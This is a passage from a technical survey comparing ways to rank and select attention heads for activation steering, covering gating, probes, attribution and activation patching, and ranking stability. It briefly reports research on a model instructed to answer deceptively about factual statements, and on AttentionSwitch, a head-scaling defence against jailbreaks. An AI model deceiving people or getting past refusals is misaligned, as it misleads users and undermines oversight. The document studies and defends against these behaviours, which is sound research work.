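In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) freeze the model and train one gate per head, a number between 0 and 1, to make the correct text in a dataset more likely. The method needs no contrasting inputs and works for long answers such as worked solutions to mathematics problems.

A gate may end near 1 because the head is necessary or because the gate's value makes no difference. To tell these cases apart, Nam and colleagues first fit the gates without a penalty. They then continue fitting from that result twice, with a mild push towards open to get G⁺ and a mild push towards closed to get G⁻.

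| Role of the head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

A head is facilitating if its gate stays open when pushed to close, interfering if its gate stays closed when pushed to open, and irrelevant if its gate follows either push. LoFiT's norm, ‖A‖, would not separate facilitating heads from interfering ones because it ignores sign. However, a gate cannot exceed 1, so it cannot identify a head that would help more if its output were stronger.

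Nam and colleagues tested the scores on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using mathematics, grammar and common-sense questions. Starting from G⁺, they compared opening and closing up to 50 gates in order of each score. Closing the gates of facilitating heads made the correct answer less likely, and closing those of irrelevant heads changed little. Closing those of interfering heads made the correct answer more likely until no such heads were left. These results confirm that the three labels describe what the gates do, but they are a weaker test of the ranking, because the gates were trained on the same quantity the experiment measures and the experiment did not compare the scores with another selection criterion.

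In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, heads with large activation patching effects had significantly higher facilitation scores from the gates than other heads did, on both word-pair tasks and abstract pattern tasks. But this comparison favors the gates because it uses each head's highest score from 10 or 20 fits. In the main experiments, between 57% and 81% of heads counted as facilitating in at least one of ten fits.

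A variant that comes closer to the contrasts used for steering fits one set of gates to preserve performance on one version of a task while destroying it on another. Nam and colleagues used one version that presented the task through worked examples and another that presented it through a written instruction. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. With gates meant to preserve learning from examples, accuracy at turning singular nouns into plurals fell only from 98% to 92% with examples, but from 98% to 0% with an instruction. Gates meant to preserve performance with an instruction worked less well, as accuracy with an instruction still fell from 98% to 21%.

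### Several sets of heads can be enough

Repeated fits of Causal Head Gating often produce different sets of necessary heads. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 72.8% of heads were facilitating for grammar in at least one of ten fits, but only 0.7% were facilitating in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 74.4% and 18.3%. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sets of heads that overlap little and can each do the task.

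Redundancy would produce this pattern. Suppose heads A and B do the same job, and head C does a job no other head can do. When training pushes gates towards closed, it can close A or B but not both. If it closes A, B looks necessary and A irrelevant. Another fit may reverse the labels, while C is labelled facilitating every time. Noise in the training could also move heads between categories, so the low overlap alone does not establish how many separate sets exist.

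Taking each head's minimum score over several fits finds the heads that, like C, score high in every fit, and taking the maximum finds every head that belongs to some sufficient set. A single fit gives neither list, but it may still give a usable set because the heads it selects have to work together. A top-K list of individual scores could include both A and B even though only one is needed.

For this reason, other methods choose the whole set at once. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) first patches heads individually, then learns a sparse mask over all the heads and patches the chosen ones together. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) compares joint selection with simpler searches on two tests of gender bias. The jointly chosen heads had a larger combined effect than the top K by individual score, at every set size and in every model. They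 did about as well as heads chosen by a greedy search, which takes much longer. The jointly chosen set's overlap, measured as shared heads divided by all heads in either set, was 0.64 with the greedy set and 0.44 with the top K. For sets of equal size, this means that about 78% and 61% of the heads were shared.

A mask can also have a fixed size. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) independently trains two masks, gate-on and gate-off, of exactly 32 heads each. The two masks share 16 to 18 heads in each of three models, while two random sets would share about one. Because the masks have different purposes, a head that appears in only one of them is not necessarily a mistake.

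### Learning the heads and the edit together

LoFiT ranks heads by scaling and then edits them by adding. Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, criticise this mismatch, and also the need to fix K in advance and the fact that the choice of heads cannot change during the second round. Their method, JoLA, trains the selection and the edit in a single run:

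z ← (1 + g_m m) ⊙ z + g_a a

Here m rescales the output, a is an offset, and g_m and g_a are their respective gates. These are Hard Concrete gates, like those Voita and colleagues used, with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. All gates start open, and most close during training. If both of a head's gates close, the head is not selected, and JoLA leaves its output unchanged instead of removing the head.

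Two of JoLA's ablations are relevant to LoFiT's mismatch. Offsets alone improved performance more than scaling alone, and separate gates worked better than one shared gate. The second result suggests that a good head for scaling is not always a good head for an offset. JoLA also did better with gates than without them, but the version without gates edits every head, so this result supports editing fewer heads without showing that the gates pick the right ones. Lai and colleagues tested head selection more directly by comparing JoLA with three selection methods from the pruning literature. JoLA beat all three, but the comparison did not include random heads.

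JoLA outperformed LoFiT by a wide margin in the main comparison between them. With 200 training examples per task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 70.6% on common-sense reasoning with JoLA, 56.2% with LoFiT and 53.7% unedited. On a broad knowledge test, JoLA raised the model's score from 40.0% to 47.0%, while LoFiT lowered it to 27.8%.

Lai and colleagues averaged each baseline over five settings instead of tuning it for each task. They trained LoFiT at learning rates of 0.0005 and 0.005. Yin and colleagues, who tuned their rates, trained offsets at rates between 0.005 and 0.02 and found that smaller sets of heads needed higher rates. LoFiT may therefore have trained too slowly in Lai and colleagues' runs. The results support JoLA as a practical method with little data, but they do not isolate the benefit of choosing heads and edits together.

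### Compute, data and sensitivity

The methods differ widely in how many parameters they train. The counts below for LoFiT, Causal Head Gating and JoLA assume 1,024 heads with 128 output entries each.

| Method | Trained numbers | Training data | Compute | What sets the number of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 gates (Voita and colleagues) | One gate per head, plus the encoder's weights | 2.5 million sentence pairs or more | Continued training of the encoder | Penalty strength |
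| LoFiT, selection round | 131,072 | 134 to 326 examples per task | 85 to 205 optimiser steps | K, fixed in advance |
| Causal Head Gating | 1,024 per fit | Any dataset with target text | Minutes per fit, with three fits per seed | A cut-off on the scores |
| JoLA | About 264,000, including the gates | 200 examples per task | Under two GPU-hours for most tasks on an 8-billion-parameter model | Penalty strength |

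LoFiT's selection round passes roughly 670 to 1,630 examples forward and backward through the model. This takes far less computation than the 102,400 runs needed to patch 1,024 heads exactly on 100 pairs, but more than attribution patching on the same pairs. Tuning adds to the total, since Yin and colleagues searched for the penalty and learning rate separately for each model and task. The chosen penalties span a factor of ten, as do the chosen learning rates.

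Initialisation seems to matter little in LoFiT. The multipliers start with a standard deviation of 0.001, which gives a 128-entry vector a length of about 0.011. At a learning rate of 0.005, one optimiser step can move the vector five times that distance. Yin and colleagues report that this starting point is robust to the random seed. Stoehr and colleagues, by contrast, list the starting noise, training length and penalty among the settings that strongly influence their multipliers. More noise, longer training or a weaker penalty leaves the multipliers further from zero.

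When heads are redundant, their ranking can depend on the starting values and the path of training. An L1 penalty is the same whether one of two interchangeable heads gets a multiplier of 0.4 or each gets 0.2, so the penalty doesn't determine which head ranks higher. Causal Head Gating's push towards closed gates forces a choice between such heads, which may be why its labels change so much from one fit to the next. Nam and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the gates several times.

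## How far the rankings agree

The overall similarity of two rankings doesn't determine whether they place the same 48 heads at the top to be edited. Comparing two rankings therefore takes at least two measures, one for the whole order and one for the top of the list.

### Rank correlation and top-K overlap

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, converts each list of scores to ranks and then correlates the ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones. With N heads and no ties,

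ρ = 1 − 6 Σ r² / (N(N² − 1))

where r is the difference between a head's two ranks and the sum runs over all the heads.

Top-K overlap is the number of heads that appear among the K highest in both rankings. If two rankings of the same N heads are unrelated, each head in one top-K list has a K/N chance of being in the other, so the lists share K²/N heads on average. For the top 48 of 1,024 heads, that average is 2.25, and unrelated lists share six or more heads about 2% of the time. An overlap of ten would therefore be strong evidence that two criteria are related, although each would still select 38 heads that the other doesn't.

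Some papers instead report the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of equal length share 50% of their heads, their Jaccard index is 33%.

Spearman's ρ gives every head equal weight. Many heads have almost no effect on a given behaviour, so their order is mostly noise. This noise lowers ρ but doesn't change which heads get edited, so the overlap between the top-ranked heads matters more for choosing heads.

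### Four heads and five scores

Rankings can disagree even when nobody has made a measurement error. Suppose that a model has four heads, that each head's output is a single number z, and that the log-probability margin is a weighted sum of the four outputs:

M = g_A z_A + g_B z_B + g_C z_C + g_D z_D

The weight g is the gradient of the margin at that head, d is the difference between the head's average outputs on the two sides of a contrast, and σ is the spread of its outputs on each side. The values in the first four columns below are invented, and the rest are calculated from them.

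| Head | Difference d | Spread σ | Weight g | Current value z | Probe accuracy Φ(d/2σ) | Attribution gd | Size of knockout effect gz | Effect of adding one σ, gσ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 97.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 69.1% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 52.0% | 0.2 | 3 | 2 |

Each head ranks first on at least one criterion. A has the highest probe accuracy, separating the two sides almost perfectly, but has no influence on the margin. B, whose outputs are large and noisy, has the largest raw difference. C ranks first on attribution. D ranks first on knockout because its current output contributes 3 to the margin, although the contrast hardly changes that output. Adding one standard deviation also works best at D.

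The raw difference orders the heads B, A, C, D, and knockout orders them D, C, B, A. The rank differences are 2 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 3 for D. Their squares add up to 18, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) / (4 × 15) = −0.8

The same calculation gives 0 for the raw difference against attribution and 0.4 for attribution against knockout.

### Matching the score to the edit

The best ranking in this example depends on the planned edit. If the edit adds the difference in means itself, the margin changes by

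g(z + d) − gz = gd

This is exactly the attribution score, so C is the best choice. Inference-time intervention instead adds a multiple of σ, and each σ added changes the margin by gσ, which is 2 at D and 1 at C. Choosing by probe accuracy would put the edit at A, where it has no effect.

Trained edits can rank the heads differently, depending on whether training adjusts a multiplier or an offset. If training aims to raise the margin, the first gradient step is proportional to gz, the same quantity as the knockout effect, for a multiplier and to g for an offset. C and D therefore start out equally good for an offset even though D's scaling score is six times higher, which is the same kind of mismatch as in LoFiT.

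A score should estimate the effect of the edit the experimenter plans to make. Dutta and colleagues' COMPASS score only partly does this, because it includes the planned vector but covers only the direct path to the logits.

Head D also shows why readability matters. Its difference is only a tenth of its spread, so with 200 examples on each side, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.2, as large as the difference itself. The estimate would have the wrong sign about 16% of the time, and adding one σ in the wrong direction would lower the margin by 2. The average gain at D would still be about 1.4, compared with an almost certain gain of 1 at C. This supports using probe accuracy to filter heads, as *IDEEA* does, and ranking the remaining heads by another score.

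Real models break several assumptions of this example. Gradient estimates become less accurate as edits grow, and Yin and colleagues ran inference-time intervention at a strength of 15 standard deviations. Because of redundancy and self-repair, the effects of several heads don't add up. The gradient also varies between prompts, but a fixed vector has to work on all of them.

Real head outputs have many entries, so a large difference in means can be perpendicular to a large gradient. The margin is also only a proxy for the behaviour, so raising it on prepared responses doesn't guarantee that the model will write better ones.

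### Attribution against activation patching

Attribution patching and activation patching should agree better than most pairs, since attribution patching is an estimate of activation patching. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) checked this on all 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* Each prompt gave three solved examples of an abstract pattern, such as AAABAAAB, and the model had to complete a fourth sequence. For activation patching, they scrambled the pattern in the prompt, replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts, and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer.

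The two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150. Unrelated lists of 150 would share about 3%. The Pearson correlation between effect sizes was 0.983, but the Spearman correlation between ranks was only 0.60. The Pearson correlation depends mostly on a few heads with large effects, while the Spearman correlation depends mostly on the thousands with small effects. Someone choosing 20 or 150 heads would lose very little by using the estimate, but the full rankings are not interchangeable.

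This check covered one model and one task. Pinier and colleagues then used attribution patching in 16 other models, where they acknowledge it may be less accurate. The agreement varied widely across the smaller models that Zhang and Wang tested.

Agreement between the two methods also varies for other parts of a network. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares them on the layers of two models that control robots. Spearman's ρ was 0.972 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.251 in π0.5, even after the researchers excluded one type of change to the instructions. In π0.5, attribution patching increasingly underestimated the effects in later layers. High agreement in one model is therefore a poor reason to skip the check in another. For individual connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports an R² of 0.27,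 so the estimates explained about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects.

Agreement is lower still when a score leaves out indirect effects. Gema and colleagues compared LOCOS, which scores a head's direct contribution to the correct answer, with activation patching. The two top-ten lists shared two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Both overlaps are far above chance (about 0.09 heads in Qwen3-8B), but most of the selected heads differed. The methods agreed more about depth, since both favoured the upper layers.

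In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS also selected several heads in the first layer that patching did not identify. Gema and colleagues suggest that other heads may compensate when only one is patched, which would hide that head's contribution. They also acknowledge that some of these heads may be artefacts of the score. Their group knockouts do not show which explanation is right for any single head.

### Probe accuracy against knockout in code generation

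*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of probe accuracy with a causal score. It studies whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes safe or vulnerable Python code, across five types of security vulnerability. The dataset has 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable programs written by the model and labelled by CodeQL, a tool that checks code for known flaws.

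For each type of vulnerability, they train a linear probe on every head's output, averaged over the tokens of the program. They then take the 256 heads with the most accurate probes and knock them out one at a time, setting each head's output to zero throughout the program. The knockout score is the change in the log-probability margin between the safe and the vulnerable program, with each log-probability divided by that program's length.

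Spearman's ρ between probe rank and knockout effect ranged from −0.072 to +0.023 across the five types, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. For each type, the head with the largest knockout effect ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy, so choosing the top 48, as in the original inference-time intervention, would have missed it.

The positions of those five heads add little to the correlations. If the rankings were unrelated, all five would fall at rank 64 or lower about a quarter of the time. The correlations themselves also have limits:

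- Yan and Yao knocked out only the top quarter of the heads by probe accuracy. A relationship across all 1,024 heads could disappear within this group, and the most influential heads in the model may be among the 768 they did not test.
- The knockout effect has a sign, but probe accuracy does not. If accurate heads had unusually large effects, half towards safe code and half towards vulnerable code, ρ would still be near zero. Correlating accuracy with the absolute effect would test whether accurate heads matter more.
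- Some of the probe rankings are noisy. For path traversal, a flaw that exposes files outside the intended folder, no head reached 65% accuracy. Three of the other types have only about 400 pairs for training and validation, which leaves a standard error of about four percentage points on each head's accuracy.
- The two scores use partly different data. The knockout tests can include vulnerable programs that the model wrote when told to include a flaw, while the probes use only programs written from ordinary prompts.

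With 256 heads, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.12. The results rule out a strong relationship between probe accuracy and the signed knockout effect within this group, but not a weak one.

### What the two rankings did for steering

Yan and Yao then steered the model at heads chosen by each ranking, using difference-in-means vectors in both cases. They tested it on 70 coding tasks for path traversal and 51 for each other type of vulnerability. GPT-4.1 judged whether each program did what the task required. The joint score is the share of correct programs multiplied by the share without a detected vulnerability.

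| Vulnerability | Vulnerable, unsteered | Vulnerable, probe heads | Vulnerable, knockout heads | Joint score, unsteered | Joint score, probe heads | Joint score, knockout heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% | 34.3% | 27.1% | 48.9 | 50.6 | 39.6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 52.9% | 17.6% | 40.7 | 42.4 | 64.6 |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 45.1% | 33.3% | 12.5 | 14.0 | 6.5 |
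| Improper certificate validation | 5.9% | 9.8% | 7.8% | 38.8 | 49.8 | 56.0 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% | 20.8 | 54.0 | 44.1 |
| Average | 41.9% | 33.1% | 21.1% | 32.3 | 42.2 | 42.2 |

Knockout-selected heads gave fewer vulnerable programs than probe-selected heads for all five vulnerability types. The average difference is 12 percentage points, although the paper's introduction gives 14.6. Most of the difference comes from cross-site scripting, where 9 of 51 programs were vulnerable with knockout-selected heads and 27 with probe-selected heads. The difference is two programs for unsafe deserialisation and one for certificate validation.

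Probe-selected heads, however, did better on the joint score for three of the five types, and the two methods have the same average. Steering at the knockout-selected heads often made the code less correct. In the code injection tasks, it reduced the share of correct programs from 25.5% to 9.8%, while steering at the probe-selected heads left the share unchanged. The knockout score measures only the preference for safe code, so it cannot exclude heads where steering damages correctness.

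The strength of the edit varies in this comparison. Each result is the best of 20 combinations of head count and strength, chosen by joint score on the same tasks that the table reports. For cross-site scripting, the reported results use a strength of one standard deviation for the probe-selected heads and two for the knockout-selected heads. Some of the difference in vulnerable code could therefore come from the stronger edit. Choosing the best of 20 settings on so few tasks also makes both methods look better than they would on new tasks.

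The experiment also draws both the most accurate heads and the most influential heads from the same 256, which all had fairly accurate probes, so it doesn't test a purely causal ranking. Yan and Yao add that intervening on random heads did not reduce vulnerabilities, but they give no figures. They expected this because they thought a random set would almost never include a causally selected head, but a random set of 32 heads out of 1,024 would share at least one with any given set of 32 about 64% of the time.

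Yan and Yao developed DuoSteer to reduce the damage to correctness. It adds one vector that points towards safe code and another that points from safe but incorrect code towards safe and correct code. The second vector is added to heads whose knockout has a large effect on correctness. For unsafe deserialisation, DuoSteer cut the share of vulnerable programs from 64.7% to zero and raised the share of correct ones from 58.8% to 94.1%. Its joint score averaged 57.9, but for path traversal the score was still below the unsteered model's.

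DuoSteer's settings also came from the evaluation tasks. When Yan and Yao repeated the test with settings chosen on separate data, DuoSteer still beat the unsteered model for four of the five types. They did not repeat the comparison between probe-selected and knockout-selected heads with separately chosen settings, and their experiments on a second model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, leave out probe-selected heads.

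DuoSteer ranks heads by knockout for safety and for correctness, and Yan and Yao describe the two sets of heads as largely separate. The two lists shared 4, 10 and 2 heads out of 32 for three of the types, and 16 and 25 out of 64 for the other two. If both lists came from the same 256 heads, unrelated rankings would share on average 4 heads out of 32 and 16 out of 64. Four of the five overlaps are at or above that level, so they don't show that the two behaviours depend on unusually separate heads.

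### Readable directions with weak effects

Several other 2026 studies find gaps between readability and control, mostly by comparing directions within a layer instead of heads. The tool-use experiment in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* compares five directions of equal length: the probe's direction, the difference in means, and three others. In this experiment, fewer tool calls mean stronger control.

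| Direction | AUROC | Average tool calls after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 |
| Difference in means, adjusted for the variance of each coordinate | 0.961 | 0.405 |
| Difference in means | 0.945 | 0.235 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 |

The three directions that separate the classes well all worked better than the two that separate them badly, but among those three, better separation went with weaker control. High separability therefore helped distinguish useful directions from noise here, but it didn't identify the best one.

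Probes can sometimes give good steering directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts with conflicting instructions. The average of four probe directions, one for each kind of conflict, raised the main success measure from 0.132 to 0.530. The direction with the best linear separation, computed from class averages, reached only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. The success measure can also be misleading. At one setting, another probe direction scored 0.276 before the researchers checked the text, but 98.3% of the responses were repetition loops.

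*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compares rankings of smaller components. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. The model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, is told to answer deceptively when judging factual statements. One ranking orders 16,384 features by how closely they align with a truth probe, and the other by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to them.

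Probe alignment was a weak guide to which features affect the model's answer, but it was better than chance. The two lists had 12 features in common among their top 100, compared with 0.61 expected by chance, and Spearman's ρ between the rankings was 0.10. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer on 13% of the statements, compared with 6.1% for 16 features that ranked high only by probe alignment and 1% for 16 random features. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between the first two groups narrowed, with changes on 12.2% and 8.5% of the statements.

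The probe was more useful when the selection also considered how active each feature was. Selecting features by both alignment and activity changed 17.6% of the answers, nearly three times as many as alignment alone, without using any gradients. Probe accuracy has a similar limitation for attention heads, since it ignores the size of a head's output.

Pinier and colleagues also find that a property that can be read from a head's outputs partly predicts how much the model depends on that head. Their concept score measures whether a head's outputs are more alike for prompts with the same abstract pattern, across English words, German words and symbols, and across two answer formats. In all 17 models, knocking out heads in descending order of this score did more damage than knocking out random heads, averaged over the first 30% of heads removed.

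The extra loss of accuracy peaked at 20.7 percentage points, compared with 42.6 for heads ranked by attribution patching. The random sets did not match the layers of the selected heads, so either method's advantage over them may come partly from choosing more important layers. Even so, the result weighs against the near-zero correlations in the code study. A readability score that has to hold across languages and formats may be a better guide to dependence than accuracy on a single contrast.

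### Pairs without a direct comparison

For many pairs of criteria, no one seems to have published a measure of how well they agree on individual heads. The most obvious case is learned scalings and probe accuracy. Yin and colleagues compare the two by the model's accuracy after training, but they don't report how many heads the two selections share. Similar accuracy could come from mostly the same heads or from entirely different ones.

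There also seem to be no figures for how far learned scalings agree with attribution patching. The closest result is from Causal Head Gating, where heads with large patching effects had higher gate scores in one model, but that comparison includes neither a rank correlation nor a measure of overlap.

Comparisons with other criteria are scarcest for activation differences. The standardised difference, D/σ, should rank heads much like a linear probe, but nobody seems to have measured how closely the two agree on real heads. There are also no comparisons of patching, attribution or learned scalings with the raw difference, or with the difference after multiplication by W_O. For COMPASS, Dutta and colleagues compare its results with those of probe-selected heads but don't report how much the two lists overlap.

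One experiment could fill most of these gaps. It would compute every score on the same model and contrastive pairs, then add the planned vector to one head at a time at a fixed strength. The measured effects would give a reference ranking for that edit. With 1,024 heads and a log-probability margin as the measure, this would take about as many model runs as exact activation patching.

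## How stable the rankings are

Repeating a measurement with different examples or a different prompt may change which heads rank in the top 48. Sometimes this is harmless, because two heads with the same function can swap places without affecting the edit. It is a problem when the edit works with one selection and fails with another.

### Sampling error in a probe ranking

A probe's accuracy p on n independent validation examples has a standard error of

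√(p(1 − p) / n)

In the TruthfulQA setup of inference-time intervention, the fifth of the data used for validation contains about 1,184 answers. An accuracy of 80% measured on that many answers has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. With 100 examples, the standard error would be 4 points.

The effect on the selection depends on how many heads lie near the cut-off between 48th and 49th place. Suppose there are ten heads for every percentage point of true accuracy, so that the true top 48 span 4.8 points, and that errors are independent across heads. The expected results are then:

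| Validation examples | Standard error | Heads wrongly in the top 48 | Heads shared by two independent measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,184 | 1.2 points | about 5 | about 41 of 48 |
| 100 | 4 points | about 15 | about 28 of 48 |

Every head is scored on the same examples, so the errors in their accuracies are not independent. An unusually hard sample lowers all the accuracies together without changing their order, which makes the ranking somewhat more stable than the table suggests. But the table doesn't include the variation from training the probes on a different sample.

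The standard error is larger when answers share a question. TruthfulQA has about seven answers per question, so if whole questions are held out, the 1,184 validation answers come from about 163 questions. A head that responds to the topic of a question may get all of that question's answers right or wrong together. With m answers per question and a correlation r between their results, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). If r is 0.3, the standard error rises from 1.2 to 2.0 points, as if there were about 410 independent answers.

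Splitting the answers at random, without keeping each question's answers together, puts answers to the same question on both sides of the split. A probe can then benefit from wording that several true answers share, so the ranking may look stable across random splits and still change on new questions.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, prove a condition that guarantees the right shortlist. Their theorem concerns a direct-attribution score, but the same argument works for the accuracy of already trained probes. With N heads, the measured top K is exactly right with probability at least 1 − δ if the true gap at the cut-off exceeds

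2ν √(2 log(2N/δ) / n)

where ν limits the spread of the score on single examples and is ½ for right-or-wrong results. For 1,024 heads, 1,184 independent examples and 95% confidence, the gap would have to be 13 points. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so smaller gaps will often do. But a guarantee of the exact list is out of reach when neighbouring heads differ by a tenth of a point.

### Repeating the measurement on new examples

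Nobody seems to have published a bootstrap or split-half test of rankings of heads by probe accuracy. The closest evidence comes from circuit discovery, which usually scores the connections between components and keeps the most important ones.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) reran gradient-based circuit discovery on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the original examples. Across three small models and three tasks, the average Jaccard index between two of the resulting circuits was 0.561. For circuits of equal size, that means they shared about 72% of their connections. Rankings of heads may be more stable, because a model has far fewer heads than connections and so fewer near-ties.

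Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was about half the mean. For attribution patching's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would leave a relative error of about 5% in the first case and at least 10% in the second.

A better estimate can therefore make the selection more stable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, modify integrated gradients. Instead of multiplying an average gradient by the total change in an activation, they multiply the gradient at each step by the change during that step:

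score = Σₖ gradientₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

where aₖ is the activation at step k. This gives more weight to the parts of the path where the activation moves most. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts each, the circuits overlapped at least as much as those from integrated gradients, and often more.

A shortlist of heads can stabilize after few examples when a few heads stand out. In *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (2026), the top eight heads matched those selected from the full dataset after 100 examples on one question-answering dataset and 250 on another. This test covered only one layer, and it is lenient because a growing subset must eventually agree with the full dataset. Selecting heads separately for each question is much less consistent. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports that targeted selection picked 89 to 99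 different heads across 32 questions, compared with 175 to 186 for random selection.

### Random seeds

Activation patching and differences in means give the same scores if the examples stay the same. Scores from learned scalings and gates depend on random initial values, random noise during training, or both.

In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the selected heads vary between training runs of a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Their method trains a selection of 20% of the heads together with a rule for scaling each head's output. They trained it with three seeds on each of five models, using 30 examples. On average, two runs shared 73.6% of their selected heads, compared with the 20% expected from random selections. The defence rejected an average of 96.7% of attacks over the three seeds, almost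 the same as the 96.6% in the original run.

The choice of heads could change the results only slightly, which may be why the instability looks harmless. Scaling every head still rejected 92.3% of attacks, only about four percentage points fewer than the best selections. The scaling rule is also trained for whichever heads the method selects, which may further reduce the effect of the choice.

This overlap is hard to compare with the result in Causal Head Gating, where Nam and colleagues found few heads that mattered in all ten runs. The overlap seems much higher here, but if each selected head had an independent 74% chance of reappearing in any other run, only about 7% would appear in all nine others.

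If the language model is retrained, head 5 of layer 12 may not have the same function in the new model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) finds that heads in middle layers are the least likely to have a close counterpart after retraining. A list of heads chosen for one trained model should therefore not be reused for another.

### The wording of the contrast

Evidence is mixed on how much prompt wording affects circuits. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less than bootstrapping did, with a Jaccard index of 0.799. Wu and colleagues found much larger differences when they identified a separate circuit for each prompt. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all between them.

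Averaging may explain part of the disagreement. If a dataset mixes several templates, its average scores combine several circuits, and a paraphrased dataset with a similar mixture could give similar averages. The top-ranked heads might then suit only some of the prompts.

Using one sentence, Wu and colleagues found a circuit that should push the model towards plural verbs. When they patched it on another sentence, the model moved towards singular verbs instead. This is a reason to build contrastive pairs for steering from several templates and to test the edit on a template not used in the selection.

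### Zero or average in a knockout

A head's output on a prompt can be split into its average μ and the remainder δ:

z = μ + δ

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that replacing a head's output z with zero removes both its average and its deviation from that average, δ, while replacing z with the average removes only δ. The two methods can therefore rank heads differently. Suppose head A always outputs 5, head B alternates between +1 and −1, and the margin depends equally on both. Zeroing A changes the margin by 5, and zeroing B changes it by 1. Replacing each output with its average has no effect for A but still changes the margin by 1 for B.

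If the margin is linear in z and the average comes from the same prompts being scored, the positive and negative effects of average replacement cancel exactly over the dataset. The score then has to use the absolute effect on each prompt or compare two groups of prompts.

An experiment on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B shows how much the results can differ. The experimenter used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that activates when a word or phrase repeats, then knocked out the layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 sequences with a repeated token and measured the change in the feature's activity.

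| Head | Replaced with zero | Replaced with average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the main source of the feature when each head's output is replaced with zeros. When the average output is used instead, head 2 has the largest effect, and replacing its output makes the feature more active. Only the layer's MLP and the autoencoder lie between these heads and the feature, so much of the difference may come from head 3's constant output, which only zero replacement removes.

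The experiment covers one layer, and the effect sizes come from one run. It measures an internal feature rather than the model's answers. Replacing the output of head 6, which mattered most for the model's accuracy on the task, reduced a different feature by about 30% with both replacements. So the choice of replacement can reverse one result without changing another.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little difference between replacing head outputs with zeros and replacing them with averages in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the top five heads for grade-school mathematics lowered performance by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, while removing five random heads lowered it by 6.0%. The choice of heads therefore matters with both methods, but these heads were selected using zeros, so the test doesn't show that averages would select the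 same five.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares six ways to replace a component's output, including with its output on an unrelated prompt or its average output over contrasting prompts. None of these is the obvious standard for steering, because steering adds a vector to the original output rather than replacing it.

### One head search under many conditions

Li, Khargonekar and Shen varied more of these choices than anyone else, mostly in Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 copies of A. The model must then choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. They measured Δ, the change in the model's preference between the two words when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

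They score a set of heads in two ways. Removal measures how much of Δ disappears when they set the heads' outputs to zero:

removal = 1 − |Δ after knockout| / |Δ|

Recovery measures how well patching reproduces Δ. They replace the heads' outputs on low-count prompts with their averages on high-count prompts, and do the same in reverse. If a patch shifts the preference by G in the expected direction,

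recovery = 1 − |Δ − G| / |Δ|

Overshooting lowers a patch's score, and a negative score means the patch matches Δ worse than no patch would. The final score is the average of removal and recovery, with recovery averaged over the two directions. The search first shortlists heads by direct attribution and by their individual scores, then adds them one at a time, up to 12, scoring the whole set at each step.

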